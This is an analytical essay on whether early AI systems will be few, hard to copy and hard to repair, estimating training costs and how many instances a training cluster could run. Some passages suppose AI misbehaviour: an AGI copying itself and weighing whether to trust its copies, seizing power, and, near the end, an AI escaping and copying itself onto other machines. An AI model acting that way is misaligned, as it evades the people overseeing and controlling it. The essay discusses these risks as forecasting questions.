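# Will early artificial minds be scarce, hard to copy and hard to repair compared with human brains?

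## What does the claim say, and what does it compare?

An artificial mind is an AI system that can do a broad range of human intellectual work, whether or not it is conscious. Much of the literature calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People were arguing about how many of these systems there would be well before any looked close. Some expected the earliest ones to be rare and fragile, a minor addition to the world's human brains, which now number about eight billion. Others expected them to be copied like software.

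The skeptical view consists of three predictions about early artificial minds. They will be scarce, because each one will cost a great deal to build or run. They will be hard to copy, so one success won't quickly lead to thousands. And they will be hard to repair, because nobody will be able to find a fault and remove it. The standard of comparison is the human brain. It is an odd standard because brains are numerous and partly heal themselves, but nobody can copy one, and every new brain has to learn from scratch.

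"Early" means the first few years after an artificial mind exists. People disagree about whether that period has begun. *AGI is Here*, an essay by a programmer who hands coding work to current models every day, puts the start at about now, because the models already take on more than one would expect of a junior engineer. If that is right, the predictions can be tested now on systems in use. Stricter definitions put the start later. Some of them require an AGI to work at human cost or less, which settles part of the question in advance by excluding expensive systems, so it is better to define an artificial mind by what it can do.

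### One model, many instances

Much of the disagreement depends on what exactly gets copied. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company builds a language model with 500 billion weights, the numbers that hold what a neural network has learned. At two bytes each, they fill a one-terabyte file, which fits on an ordinary disk. The company trains the model once, for $100 million. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model to do work. Language models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Engineers measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

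Now the company puts the file on a hundred disks. It has a hundred copies of the weights but gets no more work done, because a copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto the chips of a server. If one server holds one loaded copy and handles 50 separate streams of work at once, the company has 50 running instances sharing a single copy. It needs a second server to run 50 more, but not a second training run.

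So there are two kinds of cost. The $100 million is a fixed cost, which the company pays once to create the first model. The marginal cost is what each further instance adds. If a server costs $100 an hour, an instance costs $2 an hour, or $17,520 for a year of work around the clock. With a fixed cost *F*, a marginal cost *m* and *n* instances running for one year, the average cost of an instance is

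*F*/*n* + *m*.

A single instance costs about $100 million by this calculation. With a thousand running, each costs $117,520. With a hundred thousand, each costs $18,520, of which only $1,000 is for training. Anyone who argues for scarcity therefore has to say whether the cost of training or the cost of running each instance is supposed to be high.

AI labor is also better measured in human-equivalents than in instances. One human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one human worker on tasks the AI can do. An instance might supply several human-equivalents if it never sleeps, or a small fraction of one if it needs constant checking.

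### The case for scarcity

One skeptical argument rests on the number of existing humans rather than on engineering. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch saw no reason to expect AI to be an exception among technologies, since "we already have billions of humans." A forum writer opened a list of objections to runaway machine intelligence with that remark (lukeprog (2011), in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*). The argument is weak on its own. As someone in the discussion soon pointed out, one more mind among billions changes little, but a thousand more for every living person would change a good deal. Deutsch's argument works only if the new minds are few, and the remark gives no reason to expect that.

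A commenter under lukeprog's list estimated what it would cost to match a brain's computing power. The lowest figure the commenter had seen for that power was 38 petaflops, or 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. The cheapest hardware of the day cost $1.80 per billion FLOP/s, so matching one brain would take a little under $70 million of hardware. Electricity looked like a bigger problem, because the best computers managed about 2 billion FLOP/s per watt, against nearly 4 million billion for the brain. At the computers' efficiency, one machine would draw 19 megawatts, enough for perhaps fifteen thousand American homes. But the commenter expected the hardware price to halve every year, and later conceded that better transistors might solve the power problem too. The remaining argument is that artificial minds will be scarce if they arrive before chips become cheap.

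In 2020 another forum writer, SoerenMind, imagined a first system that would cost $10 billion to deploy. How scarce instances would be depends on what the money buys. If $10 billion pays for the hardware to run one instance, almost nobody can afford a second. If it pays for a fleet that runs a million instances, each costs $10,000 and instances are plentiful, although deploying the system still costs $10 billion.

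Other doubts concern quality. In *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that an early AGI would be too unreliable to seize power. titotal reasoned that developers fix the faults that affect a product's intended use and leave the rest, so nobody would debug the geopolitical skills of a system meant for making paperclips. One objector answered that software goes through versions, and that any version able to do much will already have lost its worst bugs. The objector cited the board game Go, where programs went from beating some good players to beating everyone within months. titotal replied that Go programs learn by playing against themselves at machine speed, while self-driving cars have to learn about freak events as they happen in the real world, and took far longer than expected.

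That reply seems fair, though it leaves open which of the two most intellectual work resembles. Another reader complained that titotal used "bug" for everything from a crash to a false belief, and titotal accepted the point. The distinction matters here because a programmer can trace a crash to a line of code but can't do the same for a false belief in a trained network. In the same discussion, titotal expected huge numbers of flawed versions to appear before any that could subjugate humanity, so titotal was not predicting scarcity.

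*Questions about ''formalizing instrumental goals* (Neyer, 2022), an essay by a former Google data center worker, comes closest to making the whole argument in one place. It responds to a formal paper that modeled an AI as an agent that gathers resources at no risk to itself. Neyer objects that a real AGI would be "a fragile machine, much more delicate than any animal." Its chips, fans and cables wear out, and it depends on technicians to replace them, on manufacturers staying in business and on international trade. Copying itself wouldn't solve this, because the copy might become a rival. If copies in two data centers each concluded that the other had gone wrong, there would be no obvious way to settle the matter. People, by contrast, repair and reproduce themselves "more or less for free" on about 90 watts. Neyer adds from experience that getting a robot to re-seat an optical cable reliably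 is really hard.

The replies somewhat weakened Neyer's argument. Richard Ngo wrote that an AGI might not fully trust its copies but would trust them far more than the rest of the world. Donald Hobson suggested making three copies and taking a majority vote. He also pointed out that Neyer's machine would rely on humans, whose goals differ from its own, but fear relying on an exact duplicate. That objection seems hard to answer. Another problem is that Neyer asks whether a machine would want to copy itself, when in the early years the company that owns it will decide. The company will start another instance whenever that instance earns more than it costs.

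Neyer's point about hardware holds up better, but it applies to computers rather than the minds running on them, because when a server fails, its owner can load the weights onto another one. Neyer also doesn't mention the cost of training, which later became the most familiar reason for expecting few systems. No author seems to have made the three-part argument in full. It combines the expense from one set of writers, the bugs from titotal and the fragility from Neyer, and some of these people would reject the parts they didn't write.

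### The case for abundance

Sotala (2012), *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, states the other side more systematically. It surveys the ways in which a mind running on a computer might be better than a human one, covering both AGI and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds transferred into software. Some advantages come from hardware, such as speed and memory, and others from the ability to rewrite oneself or the lack of certain human handicaps. Sotala lists copyability among the advantages in cooperation and argues for it by comparing copying a digital mind with raising a child. A child takes nine months to gestate and often two or three decades to become productive, and American parents spend between $216,000 and $252,000 over the first 18 years. A digital mind can be copied very quickly, with "no cost other than access to the hardware required to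 run it."

Sotala collected estimates of the computing power a mind needs, ranging from 10<sup>11</sup> FLOP/s for an efficient AGI to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s for a detailed upload in real time. A home computer could run a mind at the low end, but even a rich government might struggle to run one at the high end. Copying a mind is close to free in every case, but running the copy could cost very little or a great deal. Sotala treats the supply of hardware as the main limit on a digital population, much as food and medicine limit a human one. Sotala also borrows the economist Robin Hanson's rule that owners will keep adding copies until the wage a copy can earn falls to the cost of keeping its hardware running. In the example above, *n* grows until another instance earns only *m*.

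In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming computer of that year could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. If so, the marginal cost of another copy would be trivial. But Byrnes assumes that people, or the AGI itself, have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient, and the claim about early minds is mostly about those years.

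In another remark on lukeprog's list, the inventor Jeff Hawkins objected that intelligence comes largely from experience, so machines, like people, will need slow training in each field. Every human surgeon has to go to medical school, however many surgeons there already are. If a model is held in a file, only the first surgeon needs the slow training, because the rest can be copied from it. lukeprog's reply went further and imagined billions of sub-agents learning all over the world and passing on what they learned almost instantly. That is a much stronger assumption, because copying a finished file is simple, but being able to do it doesn't give anyone the ability to merge what a thousand instances have separately learned into one set of weights.

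### Copying without mending

The three predictions are separate, so one can be true of a mind while another is false. Human brains are plentiful, with billions in existence, but nobody has ever copied one. The owner of a model that is very expensive to run could store many copies of its file but afford to run only a handful of instances. And if a mind's knowledge worked only on the physical device that had learned it, which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls "mortal computation," there would be nothing useful to copy.

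The difference between copying a mind and repairing it is clearest in Sotala's discussion of self-modification. A mind has to understand its own architecture to change itself sensibly. Designers could build an AGI to be readable, and it might even consult its own design documents. An upload could be copied just as well, but it would have a harder time changing itself, especially if neuroscientists still didn't fully understand the brain. Today's neural networks are more like the upload in this respect. Their developers wrote the training program but not the weights. Copying the file also copies any mistakes, and the developers can't simply look through hundreds of billions of numbers to find the ones responsible.

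Copying does offer a crude kind of repair. One can make thousands of copies, change each slightly differently, test them all for a long time and delete the ones that came out worse, without knowing why a change helped. Sotala concedes that some changes might do harm that shows up only much later. titotal's worry also applies, because the tests will cover only the kinds of work that somebody thought to test. Developers can also return to a checkpoint, an earlier saved version of the weights, to undo recent damage, but this won't fix faults the model had from the start.

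Each prediction needs its own test. Tens of millions of human-equivalents at work within the first few years would refute the prediction that early minds will be few, because that is on the scale of a large country's skilled workforce. A few thousand would support it, but only if cost or a shortage of chips held the number down, rather than owners' caution or a lack of demand. The prediction about copying fails if engineers can load a working system's weights onto other hardware of the same kind and get the same abilities for little more than the price of that hardware. It holds up if the second system needs training comparable to the first's.

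Repair is the hardest of the three to test because many different things can be called repair. Replacing a dead chip doesn't count, and neither does adding a filter that hides a bad answer the network still produces. The prediction that repair will be hard fails if developers can routinely remove user-reported faults from the weights without damaging other abilities, and the faults have not returned months later, even in a slightly different form.

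## Do high training costs keep artificial minds few?

The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost using data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field. A decade ago no run had cost as much as a million dollars. By July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the record has about doubled every year since then. An earlier study by Epoch AI found slightly faster growth, 2.4 times a year since 2016. If the doubling continues, a developer that pays $500 million for a record run today would pay $8 billion for one in 2030.

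These are records, though, and a good model can cost far less. Anthropic said that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that future models would be much bigger, in a message to the writer Ethan Mollick that Willison (2025) reproduced. A new model doesn't always cost more than the last, either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, because it started from a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training.

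### The search before the final run

All of this concerns the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a company tests ideas at various scales, generates synthetic data to train on, and trains models that it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of spending that goes to final runs. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on final runs. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Over twelve months, MiniMax spent $141 million, 22.6 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3 percent of it on final runs.

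The shares are rough because Denain and Wu calculated the cost of the runs from estimates of how much computation they used. A single MiniMax video model makes up about 40 percent of that company's total, and it might have cost between $5 million and $51 million. But even if every true share were twice the estimate, final runs would still take less than half of each budget. Salaries are an additional cost. In the earlier Epoch AI study, which counted staff and experiments, hardware accounted for only 47 to 67 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4.

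The larger figure is the right one for the first artificial mind, because someone has to pay for the search for what works. A rival who already knows what works can skip much of that search.

### Kaplan's disclosure

Outsiders have also tended to overestimate the computation used in final training runs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Kaplan's explanation for the overestimates is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run.

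Denain and Wu's method gives a rough price for that many operations:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

They assume training on H800 chips, which each peak at 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and rent for $1.50 to $3 an hour. They put utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, at 15 to 35 percent in the main stage of training. On those assumptions, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $120 million at 35 percent utilization and $1.50 an hour, and about $560 million at 15 percent and $3. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well, uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost, while newer chips would probably lower it. Either way, quite a lot of companies could pay for one such run.

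However, "most" allows for exceptions, and those may be the models that matter here. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that the Anthropic figure includes reinforcement learning, so a hidden second stage can't explain the low number. Vladimir Nesov, who makes detailed outside estimates of training compute, replied that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. Nesov halved an earlier estimate of the hardware behind the mid-sized Opus 4 models, from about 50,000 chips to 25,000, but still guessed that Anthropic's next big run would use 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, fifteen times the threshold. Kaplan's figures are therefore better evidence that good models are cheap to train than that the best models are.

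Kaplan also thinks compute still matters. Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use huge amounts of it, which fits the budgets that Denain and Wu reconstructed.

### Dividing the bill

Suppose a developer spends what OpenAI spent in 2024, about $5 billion on the whole search and $500 million of that on final runs, and gets one useful model out of it. Leaving aside running costs, each instance's share of the bill is:

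| Running instances | Share of the final run | Share of the whole program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 1,000 | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 1,000,000 | $500 | $5,000 |

The $5 billion training cost is the same whether the model runs once or a million times, so it gives the owner no reason to stop at one instance. A high training cost pushes owners toward running many instances, because they have more to recover. It could still keep artificial minds from existing at all, if nobody would pay for the first. But it can't easily limit an existing model to a dozen instances by itself. Running costs would also have to be high, or chips too scarce, though the hardware a developer assembles for a larger training run can usually run more copies afterwards.

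Each human brain, by contrast, needs its own training, which takes about twenty years, so the millionth costs as much to train as the first. Sotala's estimate of what American parents spend, up to about $250,000, leaves out public spending on schools. If schooling brings the total to $400,000, a million educated people cost $400 billion. The $5 billion program would cost the same per instance with only 12,500 instances.

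That comparison makes the machines look too cheap, because a person may work for forty years, while a developer may replace a model after one. Over a forty-year career, $400,000 comes to $10,000 a year. A developer spending $5 billion on a new model every year needs 500,000 instances to match that, or five million if each does only a tenth of one person's work. Both numbers are small compared with the supply of hardware. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Even if the program cost $50 billion a year and each instance still did a tenth of a person's work, the developer would need 50 million instances, which is inside that range.

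### How many different models?

Training cost does limit the number of distinct trained models, because each needs its own training run. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many models will pass 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, based on trends in investment, hardware and the spread of compute among developers. It estimates that the first was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, its central projection is 235, with 61 and 528 in the corresponding scenarios.

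So even without counting copies, the projection reaches hundreds of models within a few years. It includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or set a record, and counts all versions of one base model as a single entry. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 isn't counted separately from DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on.

Versions can differ a lot in ability. The Chinese account of Kaplan's article gives scores for three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, on an internal Anthropic index that combines many tests. All three were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 once training was complete. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than o3 at predicting text but scored only 137. If such versions count as separate minds, which is partly a matter of taste, there will be more kinds of mind than large training runs.

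Kaplan's disclosure raises a more serious problem for counting models by compute threshold. If models that advance the frontier can stay below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a list of models above that threshold will miss some of the most capable systems. It should miss more of them as algorithms improve. The list may also wrongly include some models, since outsiders have to estimate the compute of many of them and, at least for Claude, have guessed too high. This problem also affects law, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10<sup>26</sup> to define frontier models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has wanted a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June 2026. Epoch AI's projection is best read as a forecast of large training runs, and the number of capable models could be a good deal higher.

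### A handful of developers?

Even if each model can run as many instances, a skeptic could still argue that there will be only a few kinds of mind, because only a few companies will be able to afford to train frontier models. The sums involved make this plausible. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's filing for its public share sale and found that it had raised $141 billion and made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. Very few organizations can raise and commit that much. The historical record also supports the argument. According to Epoch AI, in a typical year since 2010, only three notable models used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. The central projection for 2030 is 11 such models.

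But even with only three developers at the frontier, the leaders have been bad at keeping an ability to themselves. On Anthropic's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, between the Claude models that Anthropic had released in August (174.6) and September (177.4). OpenAI therefore trailed by two or three months. The real gap may be smaller, since Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

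Open-weight models, which anyone may download, take longer to catch up. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI judged that any new frontier ability was likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year, through open models small enough to run on a personal computer. That is short compared with the first few years that the scarcity claim is about. If the first artificial mind followed this pattern, its developer would have close rivals within months, and the public would have something comparable within a year.

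Open models may take longer to catch up than public releases suggest. Anthropic's strongest model in November 2026 was unreleased and scored 186.3, against 179.4 for the best Claude model on sale. An unreleased model from September had already beaten that public one. Measuring the lag of open models from a public release therefore misses at least a couple of months of the leader's advantage. Keeping a model private also makes it harder to imitate, and imitation is one way rivals catch up.

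The evidence on what catching up costs is weaker. If followers can skip the search, they should be able to spend a larger share of their compute budget on final runs than the leaders do. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai doesn't, and they call the evidence inconclusive. Excluding video models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12 percent, although that figure is probably too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models. The absolute sums are stronger evidence. Although their models weren't at the frontier, both companies built and released them on research budgets less than a twentieth the size of OpenAI's in 2024.

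backslashN drew the same lesson from Kaplan's disclosure and regretted it, because many plans for slowing the spread of AI depend on watching the few computing clusters large enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov was less sure, since the most dangerous abilities may still need runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If Nesov is right, the frontier itself could stay in very few hands for years. For any fixed level of ability, including whatever level one decides to call an artificial mind, the record so far suggests that the first developer would have it to itself for months rather than years.

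## How many copies could run once the first one exists?

A developer that has just trained a model still has the chips that did the training, and it can use them to run the model. Most estimates of the early population of artificial minds start there. They divide the computing power on hand by the computing power that one worker's worth of AI labor needs:

human-equivalents = available FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s per human-equivalent.

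Forecasters have put such different numbers into the division that their answers range from a few thousand copies to more than a billion.

### Reusing the training cluster

To write one token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition for each of its weights. A model with *N* weights therefore needs about 2*N* FLOP per token. Training costs about three times as much per token, or 6*N* FLOP, because the training program also has to work out how to adjust every weight. The total depends on how much text the developer uses. A rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, after a model from the AI company DeepMind, is that a developer gets the most from a fixed budget by using about 20 tokens for each weight. Training then takes

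6*N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² FLOP.

If the cluster, meaning the linked chips that do the training, finishes in *T* seconds, its speed is 120*N*²/*T* FLOP/s. Once the model is ready, the same cluster can produce 60*N*/*T* tokens per second. If each instance works at *r* tokens per second, the number of instances is

*n* = 60*N*/(*T* × *r*).

The researcher Tom Davidson did this calculation for GPT-4 in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* (2023), on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Davidson started from an outside estimate that GPT-4 took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which implies 500 billion weights under the 20-to-1 rule. Davidson assumed that training took about four months and that each instance would work at 10 tokens per second. With 115 days for training, the formula gives 302,000 instances, which Davidson rounded to 300,000. Instances can share a copy of the weights, which is necessary because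 the cluster wouldn't have enough memory for 300,000 copies.

It is easier to see why the number is so large if *D*, the number of training tokens, stays in the formula. The size of the model then cancels out:

*n* = (6*ND*/*T*) ÷ (2*N* × *r*) = 3*D*/(*T* × *r*).

Davidson assumes that GPT-4 was trained on 10 trillion tokens in four months. A single instance reading 10 tokens per second would take about 32,000 years to read that many. To finish training within months, a developer needs enough hardware to process a million tokens per second, and that hardware can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of instances. A human brain, by contrast, takes in experience at roughly the speed at which it later works, so after twenty years of learning it can still run only one person.

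Davidson expected the number to grow with each generation of models. If GPT-5 had ten times as many weights and ten times as much training data as GPT-4, training it would take a hundred times as much compute, but generating each token would take only ten times as much. If training still took four months, the new cluster could run ten times as many instances, or 3 million. Scaling up the same way again would give 30 million instances of GPT-6. The number of instances would therefore grow with the square root of training compute.

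OpenAI didn't follow that path, since GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. The relation also depends on having more data, so a developer that ran out of text and only made the model bigger would see no growth in *n*. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 model, on about 300 billion tokens. A cluster that trained a model on that much data in a hundred days could then run about 10,000 instances of it at 10 tokens per second each, whatever the model's size.

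### What is a token worth?

Davidson assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training it. They are often less efficient at running it, because a running model produces its tokens one after another, and the chips are idle much of the time while weights load from memory. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a forum post by devrandom (2024), avoids this assumption by starting from how fast real chips run a real model. One Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, could produce about 2,000 tokens per second with Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights. Meta's training cluster had about 24,000 H100s, so it could run 1.2 million instances at 40 tokens per second each.

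The example is somewhat generous, because Meta was still training a much larger version, with 400 billion weights. If speed falls in proportion to size, the same chips could run about 210,000 instances of the larger model, or 840,000 at Davidson's slower 10 tokens per second. So memory doesn't seem to change the estimate much, at least for models of that period.

The number of tokens per second that counts as one human-equivalent is partly arbitrary. People type about 52 words per minute and read about 238, or 1.16 and 5.3 tokens per second. Davidson's figure of 10 is higher than both, so it gives a smaller population. But typing and reading speeds are poor measures of thought, and a model may need many more tokens than a person to do the same work.

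That last possibility matters most. When Davidson turned instances into researchers, the assumption was that every token from a future model would be as useful as a tenth of a second of thought by an average OpenAI researcher. Let *q* be the usefulness of the model's tokens compared with that standard. The number of human-equivalents is then

*q* × *n*.

If the model takes 1,000 tokens to do what a person would do in one, *q* is 0.001, and Davidson's estimate falls from 300,000 workers to 300. A skeptic who accepts the rest of the calculation has to argue that *q* will be very low in early artificial minds. The other terms might be wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not by a factor of a thousand.

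### Forecasts for larger clusters

Other forecasters have estimated much larger populations, mostly by assuming much larger clusters. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky supposed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, take 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP to train and need 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. Karnofsky concluded that the developer could instead run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

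The assumed training run is more than 30,000 times the size of GPT-4's, which explains most of the difference from Davidson's result. How many copies could run at once also depends on how long training took. A cluster that finished training in a year could run about 300 million copies, while one that finished in a hundred days would have to be nearly four times as fast and could run 1.2 billion.

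In *Situational Awareness*, a book-length forecast, former OpenAI employee Aschenbrenner (2024) expected many millions of instances to run early on. The chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence* estimates perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon working at more than ten times human speed. Aschenbrenner assumed that better algorithms would keep the price of a token roughly constant as models improved. By 2024, for instance, GPT-4 already cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release.

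That assumption has a large effect on the number of copies. Epoch AI's model of the limits on power, chips and data allows for a training run of about 1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP in 2030, some 6,300 times GPT-4's. If the compute needed per token grows with the model, as Davidson supposed, the 300,000 instances are multiplied by the square root of 6,300, to about 24 million. If it stays flat, they are multiplied by the full 6,300, to 1.9 billion. The true number could easily lie between the two, since some ways of reducing training compute also reduce the compute needed to run a model and others don't. The run may never happen, because it is close to the largest that Epoch AI thought possible, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that developers can stay at the frontier with far less compute.

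Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the best-known version of the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He repeats a definition from 2024, in which the resources used to train a powerful AI can run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027, then asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) included the 50 million figure in its report on the essay, but Amodei didn't calculate it as Davidson did his. He introduces it with "Imagine, say," in a thought experiment about national security.

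Speed is also easy to count twice in such forecasts. As Davidson pointed out, hardware that can run 10 million instances at human speed could instead run 1 million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times. Millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions at human speed, and would need as much hardware.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated AI researchers could outnumber the leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after AI can do the whole job. But a shortage of compute could limit how much they achieve. Aschenbrenner calls this probably the most important bottleneck, because 100 million automated researchers would have no more compute for their experiments than the human staff had and might have to wait for results. The essay still predicts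 that so many researchers could use the available compute at least ten times as effectively.

A reader of devrandom's post asked whether a hundred thousand instances of GPT-4 working together would be as smart as a GPT-7. The reader wrote that the answer so far seemed to be no, and that large groups of AIs would probably be like human organizations, which get more done than one person without being much smarter. That seems right, but it concerns how much each additional copy would add rather than whether that copy could exist.

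### The brain as a yardstick

The denominator could instead be an estimate of how much computing a human brain does. In a 2020 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. Using this figure avoids having to decide how many tokens a person thinks per second.

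Take the 2030 training run again and suppose that it lasts a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds. The cluster's speed is

1.9 × 10<sup>29</sup> ÷ (8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup>) = 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s,

and dividing by 10<sup>15</sup> gives 22 million human-equivalents. A smaller and more immediate run gives far fewer. At 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which is Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next big one, the answer is about 174,000.

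Carlsmith's estimate is very uncertain. Steven Byrnes, who thinks a gaming computer could eventually run an AGI, prefers 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which would raise the number of copies from 22 million to 220 million. The estimates Sotala collected span an even wider range. Carlsmith's figure is also for a brain running on ideal software, while early artificial minds will probably run on worse software.

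It is still a useful check, because it gives a much lower answer than counting tokens. On Davidson's assumptions, an instance of GPT-4 needs only 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, a hundredth of what Carlsmith allows for a brain. The cluster that trained GPT-4 would hold a very different number of workers depending on the yardstick:

| What one worker needs | Workers on GPT-4's training cluster |
|---|---|
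| 1.16 tokens per second (typing speed) | 2.6 million |
| 5.3 tokens per second (reading speed) | 570,000 |
| 10 tokens per second (Davidson) | 300,000 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 3,000 |

The gap may exist partly because GPT-4 couldn't do everything a person can. A model that matched people at all intellectual work might have to be much larger or think for much longer, which would make it cost more to run. The brain-based figure therefore seems a sensible, cautious guess for a full artificial mind. The token-based figures are more relevant for models like the current ones, working on tasks they can already do, because they at least describe those models.

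### OpenAI's hardware in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human-equivalents OpenAI could deploy, counting only tasks that its models could already do. Its best guess was 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated, in two ways, how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. From press reports, it inferred that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used 44 percent of them, about 480,000, to run models. Chips running a model reach perhaps 5 to 30 percent of their top speed, which leaves about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses 50 to 300 billion. Each token therefore takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP, so the hardware could produce between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens a day.

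The other approach estimated daily tokens from traffic. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens, and adding a quarter for software that calls the model directly brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion. This is plausible, since Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day at the time.

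Converting tokens into workers was harder. If people think at about 380 words per minute, an eight-hour day contains about 240,000 tokens of thought, and 19 trillion tokens would equal a day's thought from 80 million workers. But this assumes that GPT-5 needs as many tokens as a person to do the same work. To test that, Epoch AI used software tasks from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. At that rate, a full working day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the total would fall to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this range with the 80 million estimate instead of replacing that estimate, because GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would on some tasks, such as translation.

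The METR comparison gives a rough measurement of *q*. A person's work came to 240,000 tokens and the model's to between 800,000 and 8 million, so *q* was between 0.03 and 0.3 on those tasks. That is low enough to matter, but far above the one in a thousand that would make workers scarce. On tasks that GPT-5 couldn't do at any length, *q* was effectively zero, and no amount of hardware would help. Epoch AI says that 7 million digital workers couldn't have replaced 7 million employees.

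Epoch AI also tried the brain-based method. A daily total of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP is about 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, enough for roughly 100,000 brains at Carlsmith's rate. Epoch AI describes this as about 500 times smaller than its main estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only about 60 times as large. Part of the difference between the two estimates arises because the hardware runs day and night and people don't. If each person works eight hours a day, the same hardware does the work of about 350,000 people, just below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

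Even that lower figure of seven million human-equivalents is far above the few thousand that would support the prediction of scarcity. It is short of the tens of millions that would refute the prediction, but it covers only one company, and only the hardware that company was already using to run models in 2025. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer. Epoch AI also compared it with the frontier AI companies' combined workforce of about 10,000.

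### One cluster or the whole world?

Byrnes argued that on any timescale longer than a few months, estimates of how many copies could run should count most of the world's compute, not only the hardware behind one training run, as some estimates do. Somebody might steal or leak the weights, and then people everywhere would run them. The AI might escape and copy itself to other machines. Rivals might build their own. Or the company that built the first one might rent more computers, because a firm that can turn rented chips into expert labor can outbid every other customer and use the profits to rent more.

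Defenders of the narrower count replied that rivals would compete for the same chips, that long contracts would tie up part of the world's compute, and that a government running such a project would keep it on secure machines. They proposed multiplying the count by two or three to allow for several frontier developers. They also thought the early period might last a long time, for instance if governments paused development or a war over Taiwan cut off the supply of new chips.

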